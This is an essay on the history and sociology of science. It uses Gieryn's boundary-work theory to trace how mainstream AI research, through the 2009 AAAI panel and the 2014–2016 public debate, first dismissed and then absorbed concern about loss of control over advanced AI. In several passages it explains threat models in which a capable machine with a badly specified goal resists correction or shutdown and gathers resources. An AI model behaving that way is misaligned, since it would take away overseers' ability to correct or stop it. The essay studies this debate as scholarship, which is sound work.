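# How mainstream AI research first excluded and then absorbed long-term risk concerns

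## What boundary-work is and how to recognise it

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI research, suggested telling the public that radical outcomes such as a loss of control over intelligent machines were unlikely (Horvitz and Selman, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). In 2025 AAAI published a report by a new panel whose members included Horvitz and Selman, the chairs of the 2009 panel. The report presented the argument that such a loss of control could happen as one of the field's own concerns.

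Long-term risk from AI is the possibility that future systems, much more capable than present ones, will cause a catastrophe, above all because people lose control of them. Writers call the risk existential if the catastrophe would cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects. Most AI researchers once left this subject to philosophers, futurists and novelists. It has since gained legitimacy, meaning that the field accepts it as proper work for its members. Much of this change was absorption, in which the subject's questions entered ordinary conferences, budgets and jobs, whether or not the people there accepted the original claims. Sociologists have studied how other sciences kept subjects out or let them in, mainly by using the idea of boundary-work. The term refers to the ways scientists describe science so as to place some people, claims or activities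 outside it.

The argument for long-term risk has several steps, and a sceptic can reject any of them. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's 2025 report, give it roughly as follows. Suppose that engineers build machines more capable than people in all areas. They must give the machines objectives, and people are bad at stating objectives. King Midas, for example, got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, but it was not what he really wanted. A machine with a badly specified objective would pursue something its makers do not want. It could pursue almost any objective better by staying switched on and gathering resources, so it would have a reason to resist correction, and less capable humans would be unable to stop it. Alan Turing reached this conclusion in 1951: "We should have to expect the machines to take control." Some versions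 add an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems design better AI systems.

### Gieryn's theory

Philosophers and sociologists long tried to say what separates science from other intellectual activities. Auguste Comte pointed to reasoning and observation, Karl Popper to whether data could in principle refute a theory, and Robert Merton to the norms that scientists share. By the early 1980s many scholars thought the search had failed. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) remarked that people still draw the line every day. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Money, jobs and authority depend on where the line is drawn. Gieryn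 therefore set the philosophers' question aside and asked how scientists themselves draw the line and what they gain by it.

Gieryn defined boundary-work as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" in order to build a social boundary that marks some intellectual activities as non-science. These characteristics can concern science's practitioners, methods, stock of knowledge, values or organisation of work. They are "selected" in that a speaker can pick out some true features of science and leave out others. Gieryn found the practice mostly in what scientists tell the public and politicians, and he compared it to the use of a literary foil, just as Watson helps readers understand Sherlock Holmes. He expected the same style in disputes between disciplines and specialties within science. The AI case needs that extension, because the dispute was often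 over whether a subject belonged to AI research, and less often over whether it was science at all.

Gieryn named three occasions on which boundary-work is likely, and he had a historical case for each.

- **Expanding authority.** Scientists who want to move into ground that another profession holds sharpen the contrast with that profession. John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian London, had two such rivals. Against the clergy, Tyndall described science as empirical and useful. Against engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe scientists little, he described it as theoretical, and as worth having even without practical use.
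- **Monopolising authority.** Scientists who want to keep authority and resources for their own group define rivals as outsiders, with labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". Gieryn's case is the quarrel over phrenology in Edinburgh.
- **Protecting autonomy.** Scientists who want to keep control of their own work put the blame for its consequences on someone outside. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences opposed government limits on scientific communication, which officials feared was helping the Soviet military. The panel blamed equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and it set basic university research apart from technology. When the same panel argued for more research money, it stressed how much technology owes to basic research.

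Tyndall's two descriptions were in tension, but both were true, because science is both empirical and theoretical, pure and applied. Gieryn called such tensions "strains", and they run throughout scientific life. Merton, for example, had observed that scientists ought to strive to be first with a discovery but also ought to be too humble to fight for the credit. Because of these strains, scientists can honestly describe their work in several ways, and their interests, such as funding, authority and freedom from interference, guide which description they use at a given time. Gieryn insisted that an account include both strains and interests, since scientists do compete for power and resources like everybody else, but explaining their descriptions by interests alone assumes a cynical profession and a gullible public.

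AI research has its own strain, because researchers set out to build intelligent machines while also having to live down earlier promises. Conitzer and Russell recall that the field went through several "winters" after over-promising, and that before deep learning succeeded, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. An AI researcher could thus truthfully describe the field as a bold project or as sober engineering. If Gieryn is right, researchers should give the sober description when someone raises machine takeover and the bold one when they seek grants. Such a shift is the best evidence of boundary-work. There is much less sign of it when a researcher holds every speculative claim to the same standard, whether it makes the field look good or bad.

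### How Edinburgh's anatomists shut out phrenology

Phrenology began in the late eighteenth century with the anatomist and physician Franz Joseph Gall. He held that the brain is the organ of the mind, that each mental faculty has its own organ within the brain, and that the size of each organ measures the power of its faculty. Phrenologists inferred that they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. A writer in the *Edinburgh Review* dismissed the doctrine as "trash" in 1803, and the city's intellectual elite agreed. But Gieryn notes that Edinburgh's leading phrenologists, Johann Spurzheim and George Combe, had a popular reputation as legitimate scientists until at least 1820.

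Combe and his critics disagreed as much about what counts as science as about how the brain works. The critics accused him of putting a quasi-religious mission ahead of the dispassionate study of nature. Combe answered that science has no such limits, and that phrenology could give religious and political questions a sound foundation.

They also called his theories too vague to test. The philosopher William Hamilton tried to test one, Combe's hypothesis that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an "exact" one, so Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant. The two also disagreed about who should judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to name a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe said that the experts had already shown their contempt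 and could not be impartial. He compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

A victory for Combe might have damaged the anatomists' reputation, and it would have threatened the university's division of labour, in which anatomists studied the body and moral philosophers the mind. The anatomists may also have feared that churchmen would turn against science in general. Combe wanted to be recognised as a scientist partly to advance his social reforms, which included prison programmes to train inmates for work suited to their innate capacities.

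The anatomists prevailed. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh seldom allowed the subject in its debates, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let Combe form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists nevertheless adopted some of Gall's ideas, while Combe remained excluded. A field can adopt a rival's ideas and still exclude the rival. Technical papers on a question that AI research once excluded therefore don't establish that the field has accepted either the people who first raised it or their original claim.

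The comparison is imperfect because Hamilton could check Combe's claim against existing anatomy, whereas nobody in 2009 could check a claim about machines that might be decades away. People therefore had to rely more on their judgement of how plausible the claim was and of who was making it.

### Expansion and boundary objects

Boundaries can also move outwards. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, applied Gieryn's idea to machine learning research on fairness and social good. They thought mainstream machine learning might either expel that work or expand to include it. They also drew on Grodal's study of nanotechnology, a field that expanded and then excluded people. Its early members first widened the definition of the field and recruited newcomers. Entrepreneurs, service providers and university scientists then claimed membership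 as money and prestige became available. Later the early members, worried about their identity and resources, narrowed the definition and policed who belonged, and some of the newcomers moved to other subjects. People who adopt a field's label may therefore be following the funding, so their number alone is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

People can also work on a subject together without agreeing on what it is. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, a sugar heiress and amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted specimens for research on evolution and the distribution of species. He needed help from amateur collectors, field hands, university administrators and Alexander herself, who all had their own purposes.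 He managed this partly through strict rules for collecting and describing specimens. Star and Griesemer attribute the rest to boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of each group but robust enough for all of them to recognise. A species of bird, or the terrain of California, was such an object. Collectors and theorists could both use it in their work, even though they meant different things by it.

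Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put discrimination and bias under the heading of safety, while a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was chiefly about models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial damage. Wang points out that a model could pass either test and fail the other. "Alignment", the usual word for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is similarly loose. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), subfields often share such terms while differing in motivation and scope.

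Star came to think that people applied the idea too freely. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* she complained that much of the literature had focused on flexible meaning and neglected the rest of the model, in particular the working arrangements around the object. By her standard, "AI safety" qualifies only where groups with different worries also do some work together under that name, such as running a conference track or a testing programme.

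### Five signs of exclusion and absorption

Tao and Varshney take the distinction between symbolic and social boundaries from the sociological literature, including Lamont and Molnár's review *The Study of Boundaries in the Social Sciences* (2002). Symbolic boundaries are made up of shared definitions and a shared identity, while social boundaries govern access to resources, status and visibility. Applied to long-term risk, the distinction gives an observer five things to check.

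| Sign | Exclusion | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Researchers call the subject science fiction or avoid its terms | Researchers use its terms freely, or coin technical ones for the same problems |
| Venues | Discussion stays in popular books, web forums and self-published papers | The main conferences and journals publish work on it |
| Money | Only a few donors from outside the field pay for it | Science agencies and ordinary research budgets pay for it |
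| Careers | Working on it harms a researcher's prospects | Universities and companies hire people to do it |
| Official statements | Scientific societies play it down or leave it out | Scientific societies list it among the field's problems |

Vocabulary is the easiest of the five to observe and to misread. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that the science-fiction image of existential risk from AI had deterred some academics, and that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk at length. But a term's associations can change. The blog post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a colleague of the blogger as saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the colleague might have said the reverse. The blogger's own 2021 thesis had described "alignment" as the term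 more specific to existential risk. This is one remark from one conversation, but it shows a researcher using a term from the long-term risk literature to keep a distance from that literature.

Counts of papers on "AI safety" are also hard to interpret. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found a broad range of motives and results in safety research, well beyond existential risk, so a rising count may have little to do with worries about losing control. The plain definition of AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety researchers and governance bodies use a narrower one, under which research on some harms hardly counts.

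Venues, money and careers are harder to fake, because somebody has to give up a conference slot, a grant or a post. But a subject can also develop its own venues, funding and careers outside the wider field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the AI safety community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Much of that can grow while the wider field pays no attention, so a separate community's growth is poor evidence of absorption, and a post in an ordinary computer science department is better evidence.

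### The limit of the theory

Gieryn studied how scientists' descriptions of science help them win authority and resources. He set aside the question of who was right, which lets a historian treat Combe and the anatomists alike. Showing that a boundary served someone's interests does not show that it was drawn in the wrong place. The anatomists had careers and a university to protect, but phrenology was still wrong about skulls. If AI researchers protected their field's reputation by calling long-term risk science fiction, they may have been right or wrong about the risk. Likewise, a laboratory may win money or prestige by treating the danger as serious, and the danger may still be real. To judge whether the boundary was in the right place, a historian has to examine what evidence there was at the time for each step of the argument about capable machines and badly specified goals.

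## How the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 set the subject outside the field

### How speculation became improper

Several well-known scientists discussed machine takeover openly in the 1950s and 1960s. Turing warned of it in a 1951 talk. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for people to interfere once they have started it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965.

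*Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post about the AAAI panel, quotes Good's argument about an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument appeared in *Advances in Computers*, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had mentioned a similar idea in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1958. Judging by where it was published, the subject was then part of science, although hardly anyone did further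 work on it.

AI's founders also made forecasts, most of them optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Funders lost patience, and the British government cut its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. American defence agencies cut theirs in the same period. A second boom, in programs that imitated human experts, ended in the late 1980s. After these "winters", many researchers avoided calling their work artificial intelligence.

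A warning about machine takeover rests on the same premise as the old promises, that people will succeed in building machines as capable as themselves. Researchers who had learned not to promise such machines had the same reason not to warn about them. This norm was informal, and some people ignored it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast human-level robots in popular books and acknowledged "a finite chance" that the process would go wrong and the robots would eat us. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, was unconcerned. He argued that making a system even reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. This was a fair description of how hard the field found intelligence at the time, but his conclusion does not follow, because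 making the system friendly could also be hard.

### The people who took up the subject

The subject passed largely to people outside university AI departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer without a university degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, used "singularity" to mean the moment when people create smarter-than-human machines and change becomes so rapid that the human era ends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word but forecast longer lives and greater wealth. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that the institute's chief goal was to ensure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. Bailey was covering the institute's second annual Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where about 600 people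 considered, among other things, whether a superintelligence would turn the whole Earth, "including the messy organic bits like us", into computing material.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these concerns a place in academia. He published a paper on existential risks in 2002, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2008 co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI.

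The most technical statement came from Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, who presented "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the broad abilities of people. The paper supported the argument for long-term risk by arguing that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources, resist correction and improve itself, unless its designers took special care. Even a chess-playing robot would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games when it is off.

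The AGI conferences were separate from AAAI's and much smaller. AGI-09's *The Future of AI*, a full-day workshop near Washington, took place on 9 March 2009, about two weeks after the AAAI panel met in private on the other side of the country. Other discussion took place in hired rooms. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk on machine superintelligence that Shane Legg gave to 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London in October 2009. Legg had a doctorate in the subject and co-founded the AI company DeepMind the next year.

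An AI professor who came across the subject in those years was therefore likely to meet it alongside nanotechnology, life extension and science fiction, and also had ordinary reasons to doubt it. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Far*. Aaronson allowed that superintelligent AI might exist a century later, but thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and no reason to neglect war, poverty or disease. An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, lists Gordon Moore among the sceptics, although believers often cited Moore's Law, his observation about the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky's record also counted against the subject, because busy people use an advocate's record to decide which arguments to read, even though an overconfident advocate can still have a good argument. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk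 Estimates*, a much later essay drawing on old white papers and mailing lists, describes a series of dramatic and confident beliefs about technology that guided each stage of his career.

### The panel and its brief

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He explained why in an interview for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), saying that the society would eventually have to make some statement "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people very concerned about intelligent machines.

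The panel's 25 members, including the chairs, were leading figures in mainstream AI. They included Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon; Barbara Grosz of Harvard; the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden; Andrew Ng of Stanford; and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005. Seven of the 25 later sat on AAAI's 2025 panel. The panel worked in three groups. David McAllester, a machine learning theorist in Chicago, led the group on the pace of progress and concerns about control. Milind Tambe led the group on disruptive advances, and David Waltz led the group on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, members met privately on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

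Nobody from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute was on the panel. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen observed in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that it also had no members who studied how to build moral rules into machines. They had just published a book on that subject, so they had a stake, but the membership list supports their observation. A learned society may reasonably ask its own distinguished members for a view, but this choice meant that the people whose concerns the panel was reviewing could not respond.

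The brief was nevertheless broad. Horvitz and Selman worked under terms of reference that required the panel to consider machines that match or surpass human intelligence, to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and to consider guidelines for research and policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The document cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* reports low expectations based on newspaper accounts of the meeting, but concludes from the terms of reference that the panel was taking the matter seriously.

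### Whose worry it was

In their interim report of August 2009, which is only a few pages long, Horvitz and Selman described the first group's task as exploring "concerns expressed by lay people", which science fiction had popularised for decades. They wrote that the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and to overlook the many opportunities and difficulties of actual applications. Some people, such as Kurzweil, expected utopia, while others feared the rise of intelligent machines, a fear that popular novels and films had fed. The "panel of experts", by contrast, was "overall skeptical" of these views.

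Many lay people did worry, and films did encourage them, but scientists had also raised the possibility, among them Turing, Wiener, Good, Moravec and Omohundro. Horvitz certainly knew about Good, since the *New York Times* reporter, John Markoff, said he had learned the history of the idea from Horvitz. Yet the interim report omits Good and Vinge, whom the terms of reference had cited. The only writers it names are Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction author who invented the Laws of Robotics. Someone who read only the report would not have learned that any scientist had ever raised the possibility.

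Gieryn defines boundary-work in terms of selected characteristics, and this is a clear case of selection. Of his three occasions for boundary-work, the closest is monopolising authority, in which scientists define rivals as outsiders. Horvitz also told The New York Times that "technologists are replacing religion" with ideas that resonate with the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. This makes the resemblance to Edinburgh even closer, because Combe's critics had accused him of a quasi-religious mission too. One large difference is that Combe wanted a university chair, whereas the singularity groups were not competing for AI professorships. They had public attention, so the authority at stake was mainly the authority to tell the public what to expect from AI.

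The panel was not necessarily being hostile. Someone trying to reassure readers will naturally describe the fears those readers have, and in 2009 most of those fears did come from books and films. The panel also doubted Kurzweil's utopia as much as it doubted catastrophe, whereas a group that cared only about the field's image might have been kinder to a forecast that made the field look good.

### What the panel concluded

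Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group therefore suggested that AI researchers tell people and organisations that these radical outcomes were unlikely, and explain "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". It also suggested that they teach outsiders how AI could improve human life and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

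Each of these judgements includes the word "overall", which leaves room for dissent without showing how many members dissented or why. The report also gives no time frame for the low likelihood, although an event can be very unlikely within twenty years and quite likely within a hundred.

The outreach advice fits Gieryn's third occasion, the protection of autonomy. Paul Berg, the biochemist who had organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. Horvitz later raised a similar concern in *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo for a long-running Stanford study of AI that grew out of the panel. He asked whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or shut down important AI research. If a public that fears machine takeover might restrict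 research, researchers have an interest in calming that fear, though they may also sincerely believe it is mistaken.

The second group's findings are partly of the same type. Its members discussed malicious use of AI by people, organisations and hostile governments, for example in computer viruses that learn about their victims and then act in secret. This attributes the danger to whoever misuses the technology, much as the National Academy panel of 1982 had blamed spies and equipment dealers for the leak of American know-how. But the AAAI panel also accepted some responsibility, because it wanted AI researchers to start work on defences before any such crime had occurred. Markoff reported that members had asked what a criminal could do with synthetic speech that passed for a human voice. The worry was well chosen, as criminals have since used such speech.

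The panel made two concessions on the long-term question. Its members felt that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to reduce unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means stating which behaviours are acceptable and then showing, by mathematical proof if possible, that the system will stay within them. Some members also recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which they thought would clarify how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

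Calling for a better definition was sensible. That summer, a commenter on a computer science blog tried to prove that Good's ultraintelligent machine is impossible, and found that the answer depended on the assumptions. If machine A can build machine B, then A can also simulate B, so in principle A can already do everything B can, and no machine ever builds one more intelligent than itself. But if "more intelligent" means able to finish a task in a reasonable time, and each machine can build another that runs a million times faster, then machines can keep building more intelligent ones.

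These concessions come closest to Gieryn's first occasion, the expansion of authority. The panel was claiming for AI researchers a question that futurists had been discussing, on condition that it become technical. But some members thought the field still had to define an intelligence explosion before it could properly judge how likely one was. That left them in a poor position to advise telling the public that the likelihood was low. The two recommendations are consistent if the second rested on a rough professional judgement, but then the public should have been told how rough it was.

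### The panel's reasons

The panel was comfortable mainly because of the state of AI. Horvitz and Selman described "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and added that AI scientists openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. They said that the 1975 biologists, by contrast, had faced urgent developments and had met amid a moratorium on experiments. Markoff's newspaper examples of what was impressive at the time included a robot that could open doors and find an electrical outlet to recharge itself. Another was a program of Horvitz's in which a face on a screen asked patients about their symptoms and answered "Oh no, sorry to hear that" when a mother said that her child had diarrhoea.

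Itamar Arel, an engineering professor who disagreed with the panel, thought its view reflected the field's disappointment and frustration at the lack of a long-awaited breakthrough. He made this argument in a comment printed with the 2012 republication of Horvitz and Selman's report. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. The members' stated views can therefore be taken as sincere. They had spent their careers on machines that could barely see or hold a conversation, and the outsiders offered no experiment that might have changed their minds.

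Slow progress is good evidence only about the first step of the argument for long-term risk, the arrival of machines more capable than people, and mainly about its timing. It does not show whether people could state the objectives of such machines correctly, or whether the machines would resist correction, as Omohundro had argued at a conference the year before. Horvitz and Selman wrote that members had reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but in their report they did not reply to Omohundro or anyone else on these later steps. On the evidence available in 2009, the panel could well have defended a statement that loss of control was unlikely soon, but it had much less support for the broader reassurance it proposed.

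The report also shows a sign of the strain that Gieryn's theory predicts. Horvitz and Selman opened it by placing AI research "at the front edge of a larger computational revolution". They expected AI researchers to lead numerous innovations over the following decades, with great benefits for health care, transport, education and science. But when they explained why their meeting lacked the urgency of 1975, they described the field's progress as gradual and somewhat disappointing. Both descriptions can be accurate, since useful applications can spread quickly while progress towards general intelligence is slow, and Horvitz and Selman noted that applications were accelerating. Still, evidence alone does not explain why they used the bold description when discussing benefits and the sober one when discussing dangers.

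### How people received it

The panel first presented its work to other scientists on 15 July 2009, at a large AI conference in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) advertised an hour's session with the two chairs and six other members. Markoff's front-page story followed ten days later, before the interim report was out, and its emphasis was nearly the reverse of the report's. Markoff described scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Horvitz told him that some work might have to be done in a high-security laboratory, an idea absent from the report. Markoff mentioned only further down that the scientists had generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, a web page about the study, lists a *New Scientist*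 article from the same week headlined "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?"

The story quoted Mitchell, who had gone to Asilomar thinking that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a Sun Microsystems co-founder who had warned about future technology, were far off in their predictions. Mitchell said the meeting had changed his thinking and made him want to be more outspoken. But the subject he named was a present-day concern, the vast amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

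One panel member, McAllester, held the view that the report attributed to outsiders, and he had chaired the group that examined it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, talked to him that week. Fortnow (2009) reported in *The Singularity* that McAllester was certain computers would eventually outthink humans and thought it could happen within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that an "AI chain reaction" would come later, in which a computer makes a better version of itself, which then does the same. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do.

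Somebody later asked McAllester by email whether the panel had made any progress in sharing its rationale. He answered that many members had supported the report's wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades, and that he was trying his hardest to bring one about. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Grosz similarly lists among the panel's findings the need to look at "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control and about utopian or dystopian futures. Her summary came after the subject had become more respectable, so it may reflect later interests, but McAllester's remarks to Fortnow date from July 2009. The disagreement between worried outsiders and comfortable scientists therefore also existed within the panel, though the published summary did not show it.

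People who worried about superintelligence found the report later that year and complained that it contained no argument, even though Horvitz and Selman had urged scientists to share the reasons for their comfort. Yudkowsky suspected that the panel's members had exchanged quick impressions instead of breaking the problem into parts. One online commenter proposed that academics saw the doomsayers as a threat to their funding and wrote reports to reassure the public. That is a crude version of what Gieryn's theory suggests, and it makes the mistake he warned against of explaining the panel's view by interests alone.

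The economist Robin Hanson, who often debated Yudkowsky, thought the outsiders were also to blame. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had not set out his main arguments in a compact form for ordinary journals or asked any of the panelists for their reasons. Yudkowsky replied that senior AI researchers would probably have ignored him however hard he tried. He also called the panelists eminent scientists from outside his field, which implied that the subject had its own specialists and that AI professors were lay people. Each side thus had a reason to discount the other's opinion as coming from outside its field.

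The complaint about missing reasons was justified, and it still was in 2012, when Horvitz and Selman's interim report reappeared in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* with the statement that the final report had not yet been issued. The editors printed two replies. Arel wanted researchers to begin by assuming that human-level machines were plausible and then ask how long people would be able to control them, and he warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge objected less than one might have expected. He said he especially agreed with some of the panel's points, including the value of better collaboration between people and machines. He thought nobody needed to cry in the wilderness about the singularity, since more and more people would be working towards it, mostly for happy reasons.

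Horvitz's own position was less settled than the report's. In a later radio interview he compared the idea that a virtual receptionist might take over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. When the interviewer asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, that there had been a mix of views and that he had mixed feelings himself. In the 2014 Stanford memo, Horvitz listed loss of control among eighteen topics for study. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help to prevent them. He still expected the harm from delaying useful AI to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced, and he wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted". But he now wrote that loss of control was a recurrent theme in science fiction and that scientists had raised it as a possibility.

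## The arguments used to dismiss the subject, 2014–2016

Most AI researchers could still ignore long-term risk after the 2009 panel, but this became harder in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all domains. He argued that such a machine could do almost unlimited harm if its makers gave it the wrong goals, and that people should start working on the problem long before anyone could build one. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than anything before it. Earlier discussion had mostly appeared in conference papers such as Omohundro's, journalists' books, and edited volumes such as the one that reprinted the AAAI panel's report.

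Famous people then repeated the warning. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could end mankind. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, read Bostrom's book and tweeted that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* recounts. Reporters asked AI researchers for a response. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), remarked that people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence".

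The researchers gave four main reasons for dismissing the warnings: the people giving them had the wrong credentials, the danger was too far off, the claim belonged to fiction, and the subject drew attention from real problems. They gave these reasons mostly in interviews, talks and short articles. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the sceptics' arguments from the press because a search for scholarly versions found hardly any. People seldom give their best argument in an interview, so it is fairer to judge each dismissal in a stronger form than its author used.

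### Who counted as an expert

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, was asked about Hawking and Musk at a conference in Stockholm in 2016. He called both brilliant but said that neither was a computer scientist. The writer Ramez Naam had similarly observed in the 2015 blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had never worked substantially on AI. He turned to people who had, starting with Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni later called Bostrom the world's first prominent "actuarial philosopher" and added that the term seemed an oxymoron, because philosophers work with concepts and risk assessment needs data.

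Asking about credentials is reasonable. Few newspaper readers could judge how close AI was to human abilities, so they had to trust somebody, and a cosmologist has no special knowledge of the matter. The sociologist Galanos (2019) offers some evidence for this complaint in *Exploring expanding expertise*. Galanos followed the public warnings from 2014 to 2018 and called the people who gave them "expanding experts", meaning people with undeniable expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. Their statements passed from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommended that governments bring in AI experts.

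If governments listened to a physicist and a car manufacturer about the state of AI, they were listening to the wrong people. But AI researchers were partly responsible, because the AAAI panel had reassured the public with little explanation.

Galanos's finding concerns who was heard and leaves open whether they were right. The credentials objection is a good reason to give Hawking's and Musk's opinions little weight, but it is much weaker against Bostrom's argument, which readers could examine without trusting him. AI researchers' expertise is mostly relevant to the first step of that argument, whether and when engineers will build machines more capable than people. The later steps, about whether people can state their objectives correctly and what a capable machine would do with a bad one, also draw on decision theory, economics and philosophy. Bostrom was also less of an outsider than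 the jibes implied. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience, logic and AI.

The objection also assumed that real AI researchers were unworried. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered Naam with a list of well-regarded professors and industry scientists who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a coming singularity. Such a list cannot show what most researchers think, but it does meet a challenge to name one expert who agrees, like the one Hamilton put to Combe. The most awkward name for the critics was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had begun to speak publicly about the risk.

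David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has long worried about AI takeover, entered the field to join the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had taken off in 2012. He recalls that colleagues in his circles dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher. GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", refers to the approaches that were dominant before machine learning. By that reasoning, having written the field's textbook no longer qualified Russell to speak about its future.

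This is one participant's testimony, written about a decade later. Krueger names none of the colleagues and has an interest in showing that the field's resistance was unreasonable. The attitude he describes had some basis, because someone who doesn't work with neural networks may well misjudge how fast they will improve. But it was a poor reason to ignore Russell's argument. Engineers train a neural network to score well on an objective they have written down, so the difficulty of stating objectives applies to deep learning too.

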